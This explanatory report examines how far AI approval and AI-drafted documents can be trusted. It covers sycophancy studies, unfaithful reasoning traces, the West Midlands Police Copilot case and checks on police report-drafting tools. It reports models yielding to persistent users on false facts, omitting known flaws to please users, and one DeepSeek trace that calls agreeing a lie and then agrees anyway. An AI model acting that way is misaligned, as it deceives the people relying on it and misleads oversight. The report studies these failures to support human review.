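|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

For each model, the figures for false facts include two to eight conversations in which the first reply already failed to state the correct position. Few officials would argue with an assistant for 25 rounds, so the results for five replies are probably closer to office use. Even these results depend heavily on how the user argues. When Tang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with a fixed script, DeepSeek's rate within five replies fell from 50 to 20 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, also played the user and judged the replies, including its own, though a human annotator agreed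 with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

The tested model weakened its position most often when an argument appealed to emotion. It did so on 44.3 per cent of those turns, compared with 20.0 per cent for appeals to faulty logic and 21.6 per cent for plain disagreement. An official who tells an assistant how many weeks a report has taken and how badly the minister needs it may therefore unintentionally make an honest review less likely.

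Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports Anthropic's own scores from an automated audit of its more recent Opus models. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, across roughly 4,000 investigations of each model. The audit measured excessive praise, agreement or apology that nobody had asked for, which is different from giving in to a persistent user. Sonnet 5 can therefore be better than its predecessor on Anthropic's measures and still give in on 74 per cent of the false facts.

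The same assessment of Sonnet 5 found slightly more replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A model can become less agreeable without getting better at telling good arguments from bad. If it approved 50 per cent of sound arguments and 42 per cent of unsound ones, the likelihood ratio would still be about 1.19. A buyer needs to know how the model treats good work as well as bad.

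### Are the model's reasons better evidence than its verdict?

A model that approves an argument will usually give reasons, which it generates by the same word-by-word prediction as the rest of its reply. Nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons describe what led to the verdict, even if a page of sensible ones feels like better evidence than the word "yes".

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A, the models became more likely to choose A on new questions. The models' written reasoning defended A on its merits without mentioning the pattern. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar problem without planting a pattern. When asked in separate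 conversations whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. Stronger models did this less often. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that nobody should treat such written reasoning as an explanation of a model's behaviour without further evidence.

Some current models write a long reasoning trace before replying, and users may see only part of it or none. Tang and colleagues examined traces from conversations in which models gave in to the user, and found the correct position still present in 50 to 89 per cent of them, depending on the model and the type of claim. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro had correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user in its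 twelfth reply. In its trace, the model described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of the reply.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gives in to please the user rather than out of ignorance. The traces do make ignorance an unlikely explanation in most of these cases. They are weaker evidence of the actual cause, because a trace is also generated text and may omit the deciding factor. Either way, someone who reads only the reply can be given a confident argument for a claim that the model rejected in its trace.

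The reasons a model gives can still be useful. A valid argument is valid however the model arrived at it, and a reviewer can check a reason that cites a particular table or legal test. The evidence then comes from that check. Until someone does it, the reasons show mainly that the model can write convincing ones, which it can also do for a wrong answer.

### How the question changes the verdict

The wording of a request can determine whether a model mentions a flaw. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. In one, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, possibly because firms that wanted fewer meetings were the ones that bought the agents. He gave each scenario to four models with two different requests, one for an academic examination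 of the causal relationship and one for advice that managers could use at a meeting.

With the academic wording, 235 of the models' 240 replies named a specific problem with the causal claim, compared with 35 of 240 with the management wording. Of those 35, 34 came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether the company should introduce AI. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help in explaining one, and only 1 of 200 replies named a problem. If a model omits the warning in 99.5 per cent of cases that need it, the absence of a warning can raise the probability that the causal claim is justified from 50 per cent to at most 50.1 per cent.

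The models could identify the problems when prompted. In a second round, after the management advice, Okumura used one sentence to ask the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". In 186 of the 207 cases where the first reply had named no specific problem, the second reply did. This share ranged from 71.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100 per cent for GPT 5.5.

The experiment does not establish that users should always add such a sentence. Every scenario had inadequate evidence, so we cannot tell whether the models would have raised the same doubts about a well-run trial. The follow-up specifies what kind of fault to look for, and a model that tends to agree with its user may well produce one. If a model raised objections on request whatever the quality of the evidence, they would be no more informative than automatic praise.

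The study is a working paper by one researcher, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the replies, including its own. Okumura scored 50 of them himself without seeing the model's scores, and 90 per cent of his scores matched. Most replies were limited to about 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, which may have cut off warnings at the end of long management plans. Still, scoring errors alone would not easily explain a drop from 98 to 15 per cent.

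Other wording changes have had mixed results. *ELEPHANT* reports that rewriting a request in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging its user, reduced sycophancy somewhat. GPT-4o cleared both sides in 35 per cent of the paired stories, down from 40, but the largest Llama model did not improve. Telling models to be less validating when appropriate tended either to remove validation almost everywhere or to hardly change it. Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives did more to make it question the user's assumptions, though some users may not want an opposing case on a sensitive subject.

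An official can adapt the paired stories into a quick test by giving the model the argument for closing the benefits office in one conversation and an equally polished argument for keeping it open in another. If the model rates both as convincing, its approval of the first is very weak evidence that the argument is sound.

### Officials and other professionals

Cheng's participants were members of the public thinking about personal conflicts, and the management requests in Okumura's experiment came from a script. Neither study shows how often an official sends out a bad analysis because a model approved it.

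The effect may be smaller at work, because officials have files and colleagues that can contradict the model, and because professionals in the earlier experiments often resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But Cheng and colleagues found in their second experiment that affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw its source as more objective. Staff may well see an approved office tool as objective, especially in an organisation where confirmation bias already favours one answer, such as a police force with a suspect in mind.

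The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues offers some more encouraging evidence from professionals. CORA gave its own answer to each question, whereas a sycophantic assistant would have reviewed the physician's. Physicians' first answers were wrong 215 times. CORA answered correctly in 171 of those cases, so it can have agreed with at most 44 of the wrong answers, or about 20 per cent. That is far below the 80 per cent in the example of the agreeable model, so CORA's agreement was some evidence that a physician's answer was right.

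An office could do the same by giving the model the question and the evidence, withholding its own conclusion, and then comparing the two answers. This suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether a claimant meets a residence rule. It is less useful for a ten-page case for closing an office, because two competent people working separately might also disagree.

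## What went wrong when West Midlands Police used Copilot?

In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended barring Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. The force put most of its evidence in writing only afterwards, and some of that evidence came from Copilot. Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, gave the Home Secretary preliminary findings on the case in a letter dated 14 January 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, published its own report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), on 22 February. The letter and the report agree on the main events but differ on how many of the force's errors came from AI.

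### How the force came to recommend a ban

The decision formally belonged to Birmingham City Council. The council took advice from a safety advisory group, a local panel where the police, the council and other bodies discuss an event's safety. The police planned their side through three levels of command. A gold commander set the strategy, a silver commander turned it into a plan, and bronze commanders each ran one part of the work, such as intelligence.

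At first the force planned to admit the away fans. It knew the match was risky, and in early September it received intelligence it rated as high-confidence that some local people planned to arm themselves. It changed its plan after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had dealt with violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. A chief inspector took handwritten notes, turned them into an email he sent on 9 October, and disposed of the originals.

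On 7 October, officers told the advisory group that they would prefer no away fans. The group's chair wrote back two days later to ask for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander's reply of 10 October contained several inaccurate statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October, after another oral briefing, the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets.

The Prime Minister called this the wrong decision, and the group agreed to meet again on 24 October. The chair asked the force to set out its evidence in writing and described the meeting as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The force's report for that meeting included the invented match against West Ham. The ban stood, and Aston Villa played Maccabi on 6 November without away supporters.

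### Eight errors in one report

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report, some of which had already appeared in the letter of 10 October.

| What the force's report claimed | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | No evidence supports this. Dutch commanders told inspectors that they deployed 1,200 |
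| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder in Muslim residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag, and official reports record three incidents involving flags |
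| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one alleged assault on one driver. People also damaged other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The Home Affairs Committee compared accounts of the serious disorder in Amsterdam from the Dutch police, the mayor and the Dutch justice inspectorate. All three broadly describe some initial disorder by Maccabi fans, followed by a violent and antisemitic response from some local people. The force's report exaggerated the fans' part. Its claim about the river was the most misleading of the eight, because the one known victim was on the Maccabi side and the report presented that side as the attackers.

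Reviewers could have caught several of these errors by checking documents the force already had. Its record of the Dutch briefing gave a figure of about 2,000 officers. The official Dutch reports, which the force said it had assessed, correctly describe the canal incident and the injured officer.

### Which errors came from Copilot?

Cooke's letter attributes only the invented match to Copilot. One person from the force told his inspectors that it came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

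According to police witnesses in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), someone at the force first looked for Maccabi's earlier visits in the intelligence system that football officers use across the country, and found nothing. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, had the system checked again, and it held no record of incidents at Maccabi's matches in Britain. He explained that forces file reports there if anything notable happens. The lack of records was therefore useful information, and mildly favourable to the fans. But the search continued elsewhere, and Copilot produced a reference to a match that had never taken place.

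The committee attributes more of the force's claims to AI than Cooke does. It saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It says the letter of 10 October included material from an AI search, and it describes the false claims about Maccabi fans in the later report as "partly AI-generated".

The committee does not say which claims these were. It gives three examples of questionable statements in the letter: that 2,000 Dutch officers had been on duty, that people had ended up in the river, and that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The first matches the force's own record of what the Dutch police told it, so that claim may well have come from the call. The committee's wording does not mean that Copilot produced the other two.

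The accounts may differ mainly because of timing. Cooke warned that new information was still arriving and that his views might change, and the committee reported more than five weeks later. His letter also doesn't establish where most of the other errors came from, so Copilot remains a possible source. The difference matters because the invented match was almost irrelevant to the risk, whereas Amsterdam was what changed the force's mind.

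At least one error was plausibly a human mistake. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that when they mentioned 5,000 officers on the call, they were talking about an Israeli national team match in Paris. Chief Constable Craig Guildford instead told MPs that the figure was a "professional assumption" about the total over several days. He confirmed that the force had not checked it with the Dutch police.

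### The checks that the force skipped

West Midlands Police already had a process for testing claims like these. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, who became gold commander on 17 October, told MPs that specialists assess each piece of information, look for corroboration and give it a code that controls who may see it. A bronze commander for intelligence then compiles the results into regular reports for senior commanders.

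The report for 24 October partly bypassed this process. Cooke found that some of its contents had never gone through the force's intelligence structure, and that the intelligence bronze commander had no part in preparing it. The chair had asked for "robust" information. The most senior level of the force approved the report before it went to the advisory group, but that approval could not make up for the missing checks.

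The force also had conflicting evidence in its own files. Its community impact assessment, which covered how the match might affect local people, contained an account of Amsterdam from the Community Security Trust, a charity that protects British Jews. Paul Kohler, an MP on the committee, considered this account more accurate and asked why the disputed claims were missing from it. O'Hara replied that the assessment and the intelligence reports had different purposes, which explains why their contents differed but not why nobody compared them.

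Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, had written another account of the violence. Roberts read it but did not use it in the risk assessment, because he thought the force's call with the Dutch police had superseded it. It was reasonable to prefer first-hand evidence to a second-hand report. But Mann's account would have been worth keeping as a check, because there was no recording of the call and the people on it later disagreed about what the Dutch commanders had said.

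Few outsiders had a chance to correct the force. It consulted the Dutch police but apparently not the police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It spoke to the Community Security Trust, whose representative warned that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jews, but it consulted the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban. The committee argues that the force therefore missed a chance to hear from people who might have seen the fans differently.

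Cooke concluded that such an exceptional recommendation should have faced more challenge inside the force. The advisory group did not challenge it enough either. The committee criticises the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that the group had to ask for more afterwards. Cooke is more sympathetic, since the force sent an unusually large number of senior officers and made its case so strongly that members had little choice but to agree. The elected Police and Crime Commissioner, whose job included holding the chief constable to account, told MPs in December that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing. In the same session, he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the intelligence.

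Automation bias explains little of what went wrong. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford and O'Hara did not know about it at first, so they cannot have trusted the claims on the grounds that a machine had made them. The person who ran the search may have trusted the results for that reason, but by the time they reached senior officers, they looked like a colleague's work.

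### Confirmation bias

Cooke's main explanation is confirmation bias about how Maccabi's fans would behave. He concludes that this bias affected how the force reached its recommendation, what it told the advisory group and how strongly it argued. The committee agrees, and adds that the force selected evidence partly to justify the ban.

The pattern of the errors supports this, because all of them except the invented match made the disorder or the fans look worse than the evidence did. Some random errors would probably have made the fans look better. But several may have come from the same bad source, perhaps a single Copilot answer, so they are not seven separate signs of bias. A careless writer relying on one misleading source could have made much the same errors.

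The order of events is stronger evidence. The force stated its preference on 7 October, the chair asked for reasons on 9 October, and the inaccurate letter followed a day later. Someone who has to defend a recommendation will naturally look for facts that support it. A report written this way would have argued for the ban even if the fans had behaved much better in Amsterdam, so it was weak evidence that the ban was necessary.

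O'Hara rejected this account. He told MPs that officers had presented their online research at the first gold meeting, while they still planned to admit the fans, and so had not gone looking for reasons to keep them out. The early planning partly supports him, because the force did not start out determined to ban the fans, but it doesn't address the criticism of what officers wrote after 7 October. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent had influenced any individual officer.

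Neither inquiry published the wording of the Copilot query. A leading question could have prompted a sycophantic answer about the fans, but a neutral question can also lead a language model to make up a football match.

### Denials and a correction

MPs first asked about AI on 1 December 2025. Guildford denied that the West Ham match had come from an AI search and attributed it to "social media scraping". He also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had used no AI tools to prepare the report.

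On 6 January 2026 Guildford told MPs, "We do not use AI", and said that an officer had found the match through Google. The committee's chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function. Guildford replied that, as he understood it, the officer had just done a Google search. O'Hara said at the same session, "AI was not used."

Guildford corrected this in a letter on 12 January, after learning about Copilot while the force was responding to the inspectorate. The committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it, since nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by then, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee described his failure to look into it as "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

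In his denials, he repeated the mistake that had put the match into the report, passing on what colleagues had told him without seeing the search himself. An audit trail, which records what a model produced, which sources it used and what people changed, could have settled the question before the first hearing. Cooke also criticised the force's record keeping more generally, and found no sign that officers had made notes at the time for several key documents.

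### Consequences

Guildford retired in January 2026. He left with almost £60,000, according to *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026). His temporary replacement, Scott Green, accepted Cooke's findings in full and suspended use of Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*.

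The suspension may prevent further invented matches, but if the original use was unauthorised, staff had already ignored or misunderstood one restriction. It also does not fix the gap in the intelligence process, which could have let a false claim from an ordinary website reach the advisory group in the same way.

The force's internal auditors did no work on the case themselves. Joyce (2026), in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, took the outside inquiries into account and still gave "reasonable assurance" that the force's controls were generally working. Joyce also identifies poor record keeping as a common cause of problems across the year's audits. A single rating for a whole police force is little evidence of whether anyone checks a particular intelligence report.

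The government responded to the committee on 29 April. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *4th Special Report* (2026), the government promised new guidance to help advisory groups challenge the evidence they receive. Ministers declined for now to create a formal way to refer difficult cases upwards. None of the measures in the summary concerns AI.

The inspectorate's final report on advisory groups came out in September. The inspection had always been wider than one match. Professional Security's *Inspectors flag up public safety concerns at events* describes the report's 37 recommendations, including a review of event safety led by ministers. The article covers dangerous crowding and gaps in the law but does not mention AI or the West Midlands case, so the clearest public findings on the force's use of Copilot are still those from January and February.

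The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against the police in England and Wales, opened its own inquiry in January. On the day the IOPC announced this, the force referred a senior officer and a staff member to it over the use of AI (IOPC, 2026). An update from IOPC (2026) reported that by 26 August investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and told five people they were under investigation. Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member are being investigated for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct.

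The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford and the senior officer are alleged to have failed to ensure the report was accurate. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer, and the notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

### Would the advice have been different without AI?

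The IOPC said in its update that the report of 24 October underpinned the ban. But the advisory group had given its original advice eight days earlier, so the report cannot have underpinned that advice. Cooke listened to recordings of the 7 and 16 October briefings. He found the silver commander's first briefing materially accurate. The second did not repeat the errors in the letter or contain those that appeared later.

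The invented match almost certainly made no difference. The group did not hear about it before giving its advice, and a past fixture with no reported trouble is hardly a reason for a ban. O'Hara said officers had discussed their online research at the first gold meeting. If he was right and the research included the match, they knew about it while they were still planning to let the fans in. His account may be unreliable, because he was not in command then and was wrong in the same answer about whether anyone had used AI.

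The Amsterdam claims are harder to dismiss. The letter of 10 October reached the chair before the group gave its advice, and Cooke thinks the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. Roberts called the Dutch information the "tipping point". But the force had stated its preference before it sent the letter. The Dutch police had also told the force that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, a remark they later confirmed. They told MPs that this was because of confrontations between the fans and local people, not only the fans' behaviour.

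Neither inquiry gives a date for the Amsterdam query to Copilot. The answer could have influenced the recommendation if someone made the query before 7 October. If they made it in response to the chair's request, the recommendation already existed and the force used the answer only to defend it.

If the errors changed the outcome, they most likely did so on 24 October, when the group was supposed to start again. An accurate report would have described one alleged assault on a taxi driver, a few incidents with flags, and a Maccabi supporter thrown into a canal. Together with the intelligence about armed local people, it would have made the visitors seem more in need of protection. Members might then have asked more about the alternatives. Roberts told MPs about one that police had used for a risky visit by Rangers supporters to Manchester. The fans gathered in Wigan, received their tickets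 on the coaches and travelled to and from the ground under escort. West Midlands Police had considered a similar arrangement at a local football ground.

Even so, the group would probably have kept its advice. On 16 October it had accepted the recommendation on thinner evidence, and both inquiries agree that the match was high-risk. The committee also could not rule out political influence, because councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the group.

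Removing only Copilot's errors would not have made the report accurate. It would probably still have included the figure of 5,000 officers, and it might still have included the claim about links to the Israeli military. Checking each claim against the Dutch reports and the force's own records would have exposed most of the errors, whether they came from Copilot or from a person.

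## Do officers and supervisors catch errors in AI-drafted police reports?

Many American police officers now use language models to draft incident reports. They are better placed to check the drafts than the commanders in Birmingham were, because they attended the incident, often only hours earlier, and a body camera recorded it. Human review of a model's draft should therefore be at least as likely to work here as anywhere else in policing.

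The most widely used product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells body cameras. By 2026 Axon claimed that 600 departments used Draft One and that it had helped to write 600,000 reports, according to *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. A smaller competitor, Truleo, began by analysing camera footage to see whether officers behaved professionally, and now offers a similar drafting tool.

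### From a recording to a signed report

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how Axon's Draft One works. Software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. Draft One then sends the transcript to a language model (a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time of the study) with instructions for writing a report. The model returns a narrative in a standard order, from the background of the incident through the officer's actions to the grounds for suspicion.

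The draft also contains bracketed gaps where the officer can add observations. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that it matches their recollection, and copies it into the department's records system. A supervisor then normally has to approve the report.

The model has no access to the video, so departments encourage officers to describe events aloud as they happen, according to the COPS Office, a part of the US Justice Department that supports local policing. In October 2026 an Arizona state trooper stopped a driver and used Truleo to help write the arrest narrative. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026), the trooper reported a smell of alcohol, bloodshot and watery eyes, and six out of six signs of impairment in an eye-movement test. An audio transcript would include these observations only if someone had said them aloud.

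Officers can fill some of the gaps by speaking aloud, but this makes the sources less independent of each other. If an officer says during a struggle that a man is reaching for a weapon, the statement goes into the transcript and then into the draft. The draft later matches the officer's memory because both come from the same first impression. If the man was actually reaching for his phone, only the video or another witness could show the mistake.

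A model can also misinterpret a correct transcript. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that they are listening. A model could report one "yeah" as agreement or even a confession.

The American Civil Liberties Union also wants officers to record their own memories before they see a draft, in case the draft changes what they remember, according to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*. Draft One usually gives officers the draft first, which could affect the evidence as well as the review, because an officer's memory is itself evidence.

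### Did officers spend the saved time on checking?

When Axon launched Draft One, it said trials by police agencies had saved about an hour of paperwork a day, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024). Axon also quoted an officer whose agency had cut report-writing time by 82 per cent.

Adams and colleagues tested whether the AI tool Draft One saves officers time in a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The department's records system logged when officers opened and submitted each of 755 reports. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the time taken per report.

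The main estimate was very imprecise because a few reports took an extremely long time. Some officers may have opened a report and left it while they answered other calls. The table gives the researchers' estimates with and without the longest reports, and approximate 95 per cent intervals based on their published standard errors.

| Reports included | Average without AI | Difference with AI | 95% interval |
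|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| Under four hours (732) | 51 minutes | 2 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour (496) | 30 minutes | 0.4 minutes slower | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The estimate in the first row is too imprecise to rule out a large saving. The other two are much more precise, but they leave out slow reports, which could hide a benefit if the tool mainly helped with those. Another analysis kept every report and compared proportional differences in time, which gives extreme times less weight. It implies an effect between 20 per cent faster and 20 per cent slower. So an 82 per cent saving almost certainly did not happen in Manchester, though a saving of a few minutes per report could have.

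Police agencies have reported much larger time savings. Officers in Campbell, California, estimated that they saved about 50 hours in total in their first month, according to the public broadcaster KQED. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it. Axon's customer surveys give a total saving of around 300,000 hours, or half an hour for each of its 600,000 reports. Officers who tested a different tool, described in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), estimated that it saved them 22 minutes per report.

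Most of these figures are officers' own estimates. The Fort Collins comparison is more specific, but the officers there may have used Draft One for simpler incidents. Other agencies were disappointed. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using Draft One after a three-month trial, and the deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing drafts had reduced the savings, according to the EFF.

Matthew Barter, the Manchester police lieutenant who worked on the trial, had a similar explanation. He told Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that officers probably spent the time verifying and correcting the drafts, and that they still had to do the data entry. If he is right, the disappointing result on speed is encouraging evidence that officers reviewed the drafts. But his paper also offers explanations unrelated to checking. For example, many officers already used templates for common offences,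 so the model may have replaced only the quickest part of the job.

A large time saving should make a police chief ask how officers are checking the drafts. The Associated Press (2024) reported on an Oklahoma City sergeant whose camera had recorded nearly an hour of a search for suspects. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing the report. An officer who finished such a report in eight minutes could have checked it against their memory, but not against the whole recording. Memory may be enough to check the order of events, but it is much less reliable for a frightened witness's exact words.

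### The errors officers find

Some errors are obvious. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because his camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog* that the officer editing the draft caught the mistake before submitting it.

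Officers have also caught more ordinary mistakes. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested another Axon product, Form One, which fills in names, identity details and number plates from camera footage. According to DonanımHaber, officers complained that it often got names and plates wrong, and one said that a 30-second form now took three minutes. Those officers were clearly checking, but their task was easy because a number plate is either right or wrong and an officer can usually look it up.

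An error in reporting what somebody said can be much harder to spot. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test of Draft One that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. The draft said that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the body-camera footage the woman had said there were no threats.

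An officer found this error while testing the tool on a past case, so a person who is looking for errors and has the footage can find a serious one. But a patrol officer at the end of a shift might have missed it, because the threat looked routine, like the invented description in the Hertfordshire witness statement.

These stories also don't show how often officers miss errors. An error usually becomes a story because somebody caught it, and uncaught errors remain in the files as facts. To estimate a catch rate, researchers would have to compare a sample of drafts and finished reports with the recordings. Neither the Manchester trial nor the agencies' figures on time involved that comparison.

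Axon's Draft One can test whether officers read its drafts by inserting deliberate mistakes that they have to find and remove. In a demonstration in Warren, Michigan, the draft said the main suspect had been cleared by "a convincing alibi involving a time loop" (WXYZ, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). Phoenix began a pilot in October 2026 in which every draft contains a deliberate error. City councilwoman Ann O'Brien told ABC15 that this stops officers from simply ticking a box (*Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio*, 2026).

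The inserted mistakes make it harder to submit a draft without opening it. But an officer can remove the time loop without comparing the draft with the recording. Removing it is good evidence that the officer looked at the draft, but very weak evidence that they would have noticed the invented threat in the Australian test. Officers also know that the mistakes are there, and some call them "Easter eggs". If they stop looking once they find the inserted mistake, the safeguard could even reduce the attention they give to the rest of the draft.

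According to records the EFF obtained, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had at least three times let officers get around the protections against submitting unread drafts.

Warren also requires officers to write at least 10 per cent of each narrative themselves, but an officer could do that accurately and still leave an error in the rest. The police commissioner, Eric Hawkins, described the early results of his department's pilot as mixed, with weaker writers benefiting a great deal and skilled writers only a little. Weaker writers may produce better reports with the tool, but they may also find it harder to see what is wrong with a fluent draft.

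Officers may also check less as they get used to the tool, as research on automation bias would suggest. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warned of this at a conference covered in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), but he presented no measurements.

### What 92 supervisors noticed

A supervisor's approval is the second check on a report. Adams, who also led the Manchester trial, worked with another group of researchers to test this check. They gave reports from a randomised trial to 92 reviewers from American police departments, who did not know which ones officers had written with AI. The reviewers were all sergeants or more senior and averaged 21.8 years of experience approving reports.

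According to the ACLU, officers had produced 20 of the 80 reports with Draft One. The reviewers made 354 evaluations, just under four each. In each one, they rated the report on qualities such as clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness, and said whether they would approve it and whether they thought AI had helped write it.

Reviewers could not tell AI reports from conventional ones. Their judgements had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. AUC here is the probability that a reviewer finds a randomly chosen AI report more suspicious than a randomly chosen conventional one.

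Yet they gave the AI reports lower marks for accuracy (p = 0.038). If the tool made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4 per cent of the time. Adams likened the effect to moving a report from about the 50th percentile for perceived accuracy to the 36th, which is roughly a third of a standard deviation. Overall quality scores did not differ significantly. A computer analysis found that the AI reports used longer words and were harder to read.

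Reviewers rated the AI reports as less accurate, but they did not reject noticeably more of them. They approved about 22 per cent of reports in both groups, which matches earlier estimates of how often supervisors approve a report on its first submission. They were hardly rubber-stamping, since they rejected nearly four in five reports.

The accuracy result is weaker than its p-value of 0.038 suggests. The researchers tested six separate qualities, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0083, and the accuracy result does not meet it. The researchers note that the AI reports scored lower on all six qualities, while six independent coin tosses would all land the same way only about 3 per cent of the time. But the six scores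 may not be independent, because the same people rated the same reports, and someone who dislikes a report's style may mark it down on everything.

The equal approval rates are uncertain too. If the evaluations were spread evenly, only about 89 of them concerned AI reports. With so few, the true approval rates could differ by about 10 percentage points in either direction. All the reports also came from one trial, so results could differ in another department or with a newer model.

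More importantly, the reviewers rated accuracy without comparing the reports with recordings, so the ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed. An AI report could have seemed less accurate but contained fewer errors, or the reverse.

The ACLU is somewhat reassured by the ratings, because the AI's style did not seem to fool experienced managers. Adams and his co-authors are more worried. They argue that supervisors' way of judging quality misses what a transcript leaves out, and that supervisors need retraining. The approval figures fit their view better, because a supervisor's doubts protect a defendant only if the supervisor sends the report back.

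The experiment also casts doubt on advice that supervisors should look for signs of AI. In *Your officers are already using AI for reports*, Dowd (2026), a retired police chief, tells them to watch for stock phrases and sudden improvements in an officer's style. This might work better for a sergeant who knows the officer than it did for strangers reading a handful of reports. Dowd also suggests asking the officer to describe the incident in their own words, which is more promising because it gives the supervisor something to compare with the report without needing to know who or what wrote it.

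The undersheriff in Kent County, Michigan, however, told WXYZ that prosecutors liked the AI-drafted reports and that the reports were often more thorough than the ones his officers typed. A transcript may preserve details that a tired officer would forget. The extra detail helps prosecutors if it is accurate, but it makes errors more convincing.

### The missing first draft

To measure how much its officers correct, a department would need the model's original draft, but the EFF found that Axon's Draft One did not keep it. The draft disappeared once an officer copied the text into the report and closed the window. An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

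The remaining log showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not whether the officer had changed one word or rewritten the whole report. Police in Lafayette told the EFF that they could not produce a list of their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, so it could produce a list by searching for the product's name. It found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

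Axon's representatives compared the discarded text to an officer's word-processor drafts, which nobody expects the police to keep. The comparison fails because Draft One, not the officer, generates the first version. If a finished report contains an invented threat, the original draft would show whether the model invented it and the officer missed it, or the officer added it.

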